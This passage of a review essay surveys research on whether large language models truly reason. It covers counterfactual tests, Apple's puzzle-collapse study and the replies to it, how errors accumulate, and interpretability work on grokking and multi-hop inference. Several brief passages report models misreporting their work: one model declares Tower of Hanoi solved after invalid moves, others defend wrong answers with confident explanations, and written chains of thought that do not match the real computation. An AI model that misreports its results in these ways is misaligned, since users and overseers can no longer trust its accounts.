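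GPT-4 had also learned something more general than a list of sums. With 16 worked examples, its base 9 score rose to 88.4%, and models that did well under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They did not test people, but they expected that people could manage the new rules given enough time. People would probably also be slower and less accurate in base 9. This argument resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's defence of human mistakes on long sentences. A fair comparison would give both people and models enough time and space to write out their working.

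Bedi and colleagues (2025) altered medical exam questions by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers". A question about which vitamin a patient with scurvy lacks might then list vitamins A, D and K and "none of the other answers", but not vitamin C. Anyone who knows the cause of scurvy can still answer. But the change makes many questions harder, because a candidate can no longer recognise the right answer and has to reject every other option. A lower score could therefore reflect weak knowledge of the wrong options, or a tendency to avoid an answer that is seldom correct in exams. Giving doctors the altered questions would help to separate these explanations from reliance on familiar question-and-answer pairs.

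### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, largely avoided the problem of difficulty by using a very short question. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They wrote four versions with different numbers, none above 7, to keep the arithmetic trivial.

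GPT-4 solved one version of the problem almost every time and another almost never, in 60 attempts at each. Random error in such a score is at most about 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The pattern held for three kinds of prompt, including one that encouraged the model to think carefully.

The wording was not too hard for the models either. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question, asking, for instance, how many girls there are in total. The answer is again M + 1, but the models solved all versions of these control questions without large swings in accuracy. They could evidently handle the family relations and the addition separately.

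Many plain LLMs scored close to zero on the Alice problems despite high scores on standard benchmarks, and they often defended wrong answers with confident, plausible explanations. Reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better on average, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of the original problem and of related ones, such as a problem about friends instead of siblings.

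People sometimes forget to count Alice too. But a person who makes that mistake when she has three sisters will probably make it when she has four, and would not go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. The swings in accuracy, more than the low averages, therefore show that these models had no dependable method for this problem. A few templates, though, are weak evidence of how common such gaps are, and researchers looking for a weakness tend to publish the problems on which they found one.

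### Which changes hurt?

McCoy, Yao and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). LLMs are first trained to predict text, so the researchers expected them to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common in the training data, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They found, for example, that models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

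Their 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview. One test was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". Decoding requires the same steps whatever the message is, but o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answer was a very likely sequence of words and only 47% when it was a very unlikely one.

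The o1-preview model was much less sensitive than earlier LLMs to how common a task was. Earlier LLMs did far worse on rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview got 99.9% of these right, against 100% for ordinary acronyms, though it wrote a much longer chain of thought for the rare variant. It still did worse on rare variants when the task was harder. If all the words in a list began with "i", it sorted them into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order.

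This explanation fits several of the other results. It predicts that base 8 will be easier than base 9, and that a model will have trouble choosing "none of the other answers". Large numbers are also rarer than small ones in word problems, but that case is less clear because they make the arithmetic harder. The explanation accounts less well for the Alice results, since every version of that problem has the same wording and small, common numbers.

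It also gives a reason to expect improvement, but not a complete fix. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not they are probable text, which works against the original bias towards probable text. McCoy and colleagues suggested that models could avoid the bias more fully by giving some of the work to a component that doesn't rely on probability, such as a program that the model writes and runs, which would make addition in base 9 trivial.

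### Which gaps remain in 2026?

In 2024, changing the names and numbers in school problems already did not hurt GPT-4o's scores. Adding an irrelevant clause still lowered scores in the March 2026 re-test, but only when the clause could reasonably be taken as relevant. The drop may therefore never have been mainly due to poor reasoning.

Evidence on the other weaknesses is older. The base 9 scores come from a version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, the cipher scores from September 2024, and the reasoning models that made mistakes on the problems about Alice's family date from 2024 and early 2025. We can't tell from these results whether a model of late 2026 would fail in the same way. Reasoning models did better than plain LLMs on both the ciphers and the Alice problems, but they were still sensitive to small changes in both.

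Running the published Alice questions on a current model would not settle this, because the problem has been public since 2024 and the model may have trained on it. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on such problems, and its scores rose from near zero to strong on every version. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on versions written before and after the model's release, and saw signs that the older ones had leaked into its training data. A useful re-test would need new templates as simple as the original, several versions of each, and a group of people answering the same questions.

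## Does reasoning hold up as problems get longer?

Besides changing the names in a word problem, researchers can keep the rules fixed and make the problem longer. This is a good test of whether a model has a valid method, because a valid method works at any length. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested LLMs on multiplication and on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. They suggested that transformers, the network design behind today's LLMs, cannot compute functions built up from many simpler ones. Later reasoning models produce long chains of thought, which give them room to work through every step. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a test of whether that was enough for the models to solve longer problems.

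### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, so they could see exactly where an attempt went wrong.

| Puzzle | Goal | Moves needed | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | 7 to 8 discs (127 to 255 moves) |
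| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers by sliding and jumping forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of N blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

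They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller version of R1, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. For R1 and Claude, they also tested counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. On small puzzles, these plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote much less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero.

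As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models' chains of thought got longer until the models were close to collapse, and then got shorter, even though most were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). This shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Carrying out a known procedure should take much less work than finding one, so the researchers saw this as a sign that the models could not reliably follow logical steps. They got the same result on Checker Jumping, but it is weaker evidence because the procedure they supplied was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. Following it can take far more steps than the solution itself.

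The models' mistakes were also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disc Hanoi puzzle but fewer than 50 of the twelve-disc one, although the method is the same. It nearly always solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but got no further than move 4 of the 11-move river-crossing puzzle. The researchers suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit McCoy and colleagues' finding that LLMs do better on tasks common in their training data.

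### Which findings survived the replies?

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people. Apple had tested the models on such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper, but argued that their finding still held because the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

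Lawsen also argued that the models had reached their token limit. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 would exceed the limit. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed well before the limit. He proposed instead that they chose to stop early, and cited a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some incomplete answers and part of the fall in effort, but it cannot explain a wrong move early in the list. In Apple's eight-disc runs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

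When Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it from memory. Their success shows that they can state the method, but not that they can carry it out by themselves. Shojaee and colleagues made a similar point when they defended their ban on tools by comparing it to a maths exam that requires students to integrate by hand.

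Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the space explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached, so no single answer had to be long. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four discs, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

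River Crossing gave nearly the opposite result. When the test included only solvable cases, Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. This takes close to 200 crossings, but the solution is simple because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were hardest, since few sequences of crossings work. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had collapsed at three pairs, so that collapse does not extend to reasoning models in general.

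A different model also failed on Tower of Hanoi at about the same puzzle size, even with enough space to write its answer, so the collapse was not just a result of limited space. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute it to the structure of the puzzle. The length of the solution could also explain it, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right, however many requests they were spread over.

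Neither study tested people. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, took Apple's results as a sign that such models are very unlikely to lead to AGI, since Herbert Simon had solved Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. It acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but replied that people invented computers precisely to do long, tedious tasks without mistakes. This is a fair complaint about the models' usefulness, but the human errors weaken the case that such mistakes show an inability to reason, unless we conclude that the people who make them can't reason either.

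### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

Tower of Hanoi with ten discs needs 1,023 moves. A model that makes the right move 99.9% of the time would finish only about 36% of its attempts, and would need about 99.93% for even odds. The same formula gives the number of steps that a model can complete half the time:

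$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that a benchmark of short questions can make progress look slow, since a gain of less than one percentage point can mean a tenfold gain in the length of task. (The testing organisation METR measures a similar length for practical tasks, in hours of human work.)

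The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the attempt, but a model that corrects its mistakes can succeed with a much higher error rate. The formula also assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely, but it often does. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark designed to resist contamination, describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi without a long chain of thought. It played correctly up to move 22, then put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It made invalid moves for another 40 steps and reported the puzzle solved at move 63, although the solution takes at least 127 moves.

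Sinha and colleagues measured how well models carry out a long task when they do not have to plan it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between -99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

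Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even when the record contained only correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text explained some of the decline. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Much larger models lost almost no accuracy over 100 turns with a correct record, but still got worse after seeing mistakes. The researchers' explanation is that a network trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

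Qwen3 models with a long chain of thought did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, because the test removed their earlier chains of thought from the record. Removing earlier turns from the record also helped the plain models, which supports the second explanation.

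In a final test, models had to add up a whole list of words in a single answer. The researchers looked for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If errors were independent, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per word to reach 2,176, and Gemini about 99.8% to reach 120. These four models all date from 2025, so the length at which one model fails is a poor predictor of where another will, even within the same year. The task is also less demanding than Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas every Hanoi move depends on where the earlier moves left the discs.

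### Noise or a failure to reason?

A constant error rate does not explain Apple's results. A model that solves the five-disc puzzle 97% of the time gets about 99.9% of its moves right, and at that rate it would solve the eight-disc puzzle 77% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Shojaee and colleagues also showed that randomness in how a model picks its words was not the main cause. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% at eight discs with the usual randomness and collapsed at that size without it.

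Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for such a sudden drop. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the text that matter for the next word. If attention is slightly inaccurate, the inaccuracies accumulate over a long text, and the model makes a mistake once their total crosses a threshold. In the simple case where the accumulated error can point in two directions, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c reduces to

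$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where r measures the noise. The table sets r at 0.0001 for illustration, and compares the result with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 255 | 31% | 14% |
| 1,023 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With accumulating noise, a model can look almost perfect on short problems and then fail abruptly, without any change in its method.

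Raju and Netrapalli tested this on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For Tower of Hanoi, they labelled ten discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work, and supplied a rule that gives each move directly. To find move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, and the decline fitted their formula. Because the models only had to apply the rule, they concluded that accumulated noise had caused the failures.

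A good fit is not proof of the mechanism, particularly as a different assumption about how the noise grows fitted about as well. An experiment on multiplication gives more direct support. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which attaches a label to each digit and should make it easier for attention to find the right one. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes both Gemini models.)

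Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies similar puzzles, defines it as keeping track of the state and obeying the rules over a sequence of steps. By that definition, a model that loses its place has failed to reason. Sinha and colleagues treat carrying out a plan as a separate skill, and say that the models Apple tested knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew a similar distinction in defence of people, between having a sound method and having enough memory to use it.

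However, that defence requires the model to have one sound method, and models do not always seem to have one. Raju and Netrapalli's formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro at all on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. They suspected the model was switching between methods, and when they made it follow one set procedure, the formula fitted again. Claude's early mistakes on twelve discs might have a similar cause. Noise probably explains much of the collapse on long puzzles, but these results suggest that some models also do not use the same procedure at every length.

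### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) that their system, MAKER, had solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A single run through that many independent steps would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per step to have a 50% chance of success. MAKER split the puzzle into single moves, sampled several answers for each move, and chose among them by vote.

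Voting reduces errors very quickly when they are independent. Suppose that each answer is wrong one time in 1,000, all wrong answers agree, and the first option to get three votes wins. A wrong move then needs three wrong votes before three right ones, which has a probability of about

$$10 \times 0.001^3 = 10^{-8}$$

Over the whole puzzle, this leaves about a 99% chance of no mistakes. If each answer were wrong one time in 100, voting would still leave about ten wrong moves. Voting also cannot fix a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few steps needed many more votes than the rest, and they discarded suspicious answers to reduce such repeated errors.

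Completing the million moves was mainly a success of the harness. The model had to be very accurate on each move, but people designed the division into moves and the voting rule, and the model never had to keep a long solution on track by itself. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the puzzle up, though into several moves at a time and without votes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at eight discs. The million-move result does show that a system can complete very long tasks even if one of its components makes mistakes. The method is harder to apply where nobody can divide up the work in advance, or where good answers differ too much for votes to be counted.

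Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, built error control into a small network for Sudoku. On each pass, the network crosses out the digits it judges impossible in each cell. If this does not solve the puzzle, the system guesses a digit and continues, starting again if it detects a contradiction. After training on 1,000 puzzles, it solved 99.999% of 422,786 hard ones. Because it can decline to answer, it gave only four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. This is evidence of reliability over many steps, but all the puzzles were the same size, so it does not test generalisation to longer problems.

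### Larger maps and more turns

Apple's researchers did not know what their models had trained on, so they could not say which puzzle sizes were new to the models. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training their own models to find routes on grid maps, then testing them on larger maps. Success on the larger maps depended heavily on the format of the maps and the chains of thought. Chains that combined coordinates with verbal descriptions worked best on larger maps, while chains that copied the steps of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, worked best on maps like those in training. Models given the map as text consistently did better than those given it as an image.

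Accuracy also dropped sharply on maps where the shortest route needed many turns or many different directions, and further training on such maps restored much of the lost accuracy. As with CLIP and drawings, performance depended on what the training data covered. Developers can often fix such a weakness once they know about it, but a fix that relies on more examples is weak evidence that the model has learned a method that works on every map.

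Shojaee, Dellibarda Varela, Raju and their colleagues all tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their results do not show how many discs a model from late 2026 could manage. A useful re-test would ban tools and voting, label the discs at random as Raju and Netrapalli did, and record where each attempt first goes wrong. An error rate that stayed about the same however many discs there were would be good evidence that the model was using one method throughout.

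## What are models computing when they appear to reason?

A model's scores and mistakes give only indirect evidence of how it reaches its answers. Researchers can get more direct evidence by training a model from scratch, so that they know everything in its training data, or by examining the activity inside a trained network while it produces an answer.

### A model that has seen only letter puzzles

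Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models only on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places away in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. A typical problem consisted of a string and two operations to carry out in order. The models learned to write the result of the first operation before the final answer, as a miniature chain of thought.

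The researchers then changed the task or the length of the strings.

| Training problems | Test problems | Working and answer both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination | The same combination | 100% |
| Replace twice; replace, then move; move, then replace | Move twice | 0.01% |
| Replace twice | Move twice | 0% |
| Strings of four letters | Strings of three or five letters | 0% |

The models added or dropped letters on strings of a new length to get back to the length they had learned. Accuracy also fell steadily when the researchers changed the question's format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that comes from patterns in the training data rather than logical inference.

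Some of these tests were impossible to pass. Training a model only to replace letters gives it no information about what the instruction to move them means, just as the training data for Lake and Baroni's networks contained little evidence about "jump". The format test is also hard to interpret, because deleting a symbol can change the question. In one published failure, the deletion turned a two-step problem into a one-step problem.

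The second row of the table is the fairest test, since the models had trained on both operations. They always got the first step right but almost never the final answer. In the training data, whenever the first operation was a move, the second was a replacement, so a network could fit every example by learning that order and ignoring the second instruction. Geirhos and colleagues described shortcuts of this kind in image classifiers. A model quickly learned the previously unseen combinations once they made up roughly 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch, but it could equally mean that the network had already learned most of what the task required.

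The models' small size alone does not explain the failures. The smallest model in the study had 62,000 parameters (adjustable values), but the largest one trained from scratch had 3 billion and failed in the same way. The researchers also trained two existing LLMs further on the puzzles. On new combinations, Llama 3 8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%.

The narrowness of the training is a more serious problem. A network with 3 billion parameters trained only on letter puzzles has had no more opportunity than a tiny one to learn how instructions work in general. The two existing LLMs had much broader training, but they were then trained on about 3 million examples in a single format. After training on two-step puzzles, both scored 0% on one-step puzzles, which suggests that the extra training had overridden more flexible behaviour. The study is good evidence that a chain of thought does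 not by itself make a narrowly trained model general, but it is much weaker evidence about a model trained on most of the public web. In The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, a reporter found that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved a leap-year question that the study had used as an example of faulty reasoning.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999,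 where 1 is a perfect fit.

To find out what the network had learned, they used a test they call an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data allow several. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a theory and list the quantities it depends on. For Newton's mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the state.
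2. Create 100 small datasets. Each pairs 100 orbits with numbers calculated from the state by a simple formula, and the formula differs from one dataset to the next.
3. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of orbits. If the network relies on the state, its copies should treat orbits in similar states alike and orbits in different states differently. A reference model that receives the state directly shows how closely they should match.

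The network did badly. Its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict the force of gravity, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they ran the same procedure on a model that received the true state, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

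Networks trained on the board game Othello help explain how a model can predict well even though it represents the state poorly. They learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves. The move they ranked highest was legal more than 99% of the time, but when the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

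*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit result partly to how Vafa's team had encoded the data, sorting each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. The network began with no information about which bins were neighbours and learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances or forces. Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to make the network more stable, and varied how many past positions it was given.

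| Positions visible | How well the force can be read from the network (R²) | How well the shape of the ellipse can be read (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when it was given a long history of the planet's positions, but it computed forces when it was given only two, which provide the planet's location and velocity. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not favour Newton's method.

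Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew the physics, much as the designer of a convolutional network built in the answer to Marcus's copying task. They gave every sun the same mass, which made the force easier to learn. Vafa's probe tests whether a network would use a quantity in a new task, and being able to read the quantity from the network does not show that it would. Still, their results weaken the conclusion that transformers cannot learn such laws. Kepler's ellipses are also much more than a memorised list of orbits, because they hold for any planet moving under the pull of one dominant sun, though they would help little with a spacecraft that fires its engines.

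### Right answers from partial rules

A network can do arithmetic by combining many simple patterns, without memorising each answer or following a textbook method. Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), examined individual neurons (small units of the network) in LLMs doing arithmetic. They found that many neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within some range or with particular digits, and raise the probability of answers that fit. Suppose that for 47 + 35 one neuron makes answers between 75 and 85 more likely, and another does the same for answers ending in 2. Neither neuron computes the sum, but 82 is the only answer that fits both patterns.

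The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. It generalises better than a memorised table, because the same neuron helps with thousands of different sums. But nothing guarantees that the neurons cover every case, and gaps are more likely where training examples were rare. A model that works this way could be very accurate on ordinary sums but much worse in base 9, as GPT-4 was, or could become erratic as the numbers get longer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Nobody has shown that such heuristics caused those failures.

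In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) estimated how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens had influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. But when they solved mathematical problems of the same type, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on the others. The most influential documents often demonstrated a procedure, for example with a formula or computer code.

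That is hard to explain if the models were looking up stored answers. But the study covered only three simple kinds of problem, and its results are compatible with a weaker version of Zhao's claim, in which a model may apply a procedure to numbers it has never seen but still needs to have seen the procedure itself. *Procedural Pretraining* (January 2026) found that models learned language, code and mathematics better if they first trained on abstract procedural data, which offers some further support for the idea that procedures are a separate thing to learn.

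### How a network found an exact method

The clearest case of a network learning a valid procedure comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on examples of such sums without giving it the rule (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). It soon got every training example right but did badly on unseen sums, so it had memorised the examples. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

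Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network was computing its answers. It turned each number into an angle, so that a became wa, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It combined the two angles using a standard trigonometric identity:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

The network then favoured the answer c for which cos w(a + b − c) was largest, which happens when c matches the position of a + b on the clock. In the example with k = 1, 55 is a turn of about 175° and 71 a turn of about 226°. Together they make 401°, or one full turn and 41°, which is the position of 13. The network used several values of k at once, which made the correct answer stand out more.

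To test this explanation, the researchers deleted either the frequencies (values of k) that the method used or all the others, and measured the network's error at each stage of training. The general method began forming gradually, well before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The jump came as the network removed its memorised answers, which had been interfering.

Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which helps to explain why the network ended up using the general method. Memorising needs more capacity with every additional example, while a general method needs the same capacity however many sums it covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, reports that researchers used this explanation to correctly predict a reverse effect called ungrokking, in which a network that had generalised returns to memorising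 when it trains on too little data.

This network reasons even in the strict sense, since its procedure is valid for the whole class of problems. But that class contains only 12,769 sums, all from the same table as the training examples, and the network cannot represent a 114th number. This example shows that ordinary training can produce an exact method, but not that the method extends beyond the cases the network was built for. Larger models trained on varied text have no single, well-defined task like this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of analysis most completely.

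### Combining stored facts

Models can find it hard to use facts they learned in training in a new way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who directed the film, the models were no more likely to give her name than a random one. This looks even worse than a failure on Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and the girl, because the original statement and its reversal express the same fact.

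However, the problem lies mainly in how models store and retrieve facts, since the same models can reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt. An ordinary LLM learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so training on the sentence about Barrington helps it recall the film from her name but not her name from the film. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the weakness remained even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. Training on text in both directions greatly reduced it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with 0% for Llama.

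Another way to test how flexibly a model uses its knowledge is to ask it a question that requires two facts without letting it write out its working. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The right answer is Austin, but a model could produce it because Dallas and Austin often appear together in text. The researchers found an intermediate step inside the network that represented Texas. They could also manipulate that step, which is stronger evidence that the model uses it than detecting it alone, because a network can represent something that plays no part in its answer.

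A production model can draw a two-step inference without writing down the first step, but a few traced examples do not show how often this happens. Large-scale tests have to rule out shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) does this by leaving out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts to models including GPT-4o, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, so two-step inference was not itself the difficulty. Models may store real facts in a form that is easier to combine because those facts appear in many contexts.

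Newer models do better on real facts. Around the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon).

| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

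If every link were equally difficult and mistakes were independent, a model that answered 60% of two-link questions correctly would answer about 46% of three-link questions correctly, and one that scored 31% would score about 17%. Both models did worse. The longer questions may have used harder facts, but a transformer also has a limited number of steps to look up facts before answering.

### What written steps add

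A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but a calculation in which each step depends on the previous result can quickly use up the layers. A person tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles only has to work out one small change at a time if they can write down the order after each shuffle. A transformer with a chain of thought can do the same by reading back what it has written.

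According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place idealised transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps within a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems, however long the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, showed that written steps extend this range. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input (its square or cube, for example), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they can simulate any computer program. Most researchers believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

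Dziri and colleagues question whether transformers can compute functions built from many simpler ones. Their doubts are therefore much stronger for a model that answers immediately than for one that can write out its working. The theorems also give a reason to expect a chain of thought to help with more than presentation. But they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them. Zhao's models wrote out their steps and still failed on new combinations.

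A model's written chain of reasoning also doesn't always show how it reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which final answers often stayed the same after researchers corrupted or removed the intermediate steps. In their own tests, they took a model that had learned to replace letters and then move them, and told it to do the two steps in the opposite order. It got every answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but its written steps were wrong every time. A separate question is whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models new procedures or makes them better at using familiar ones.

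## Does reinforcement learning teach models new reasoning?

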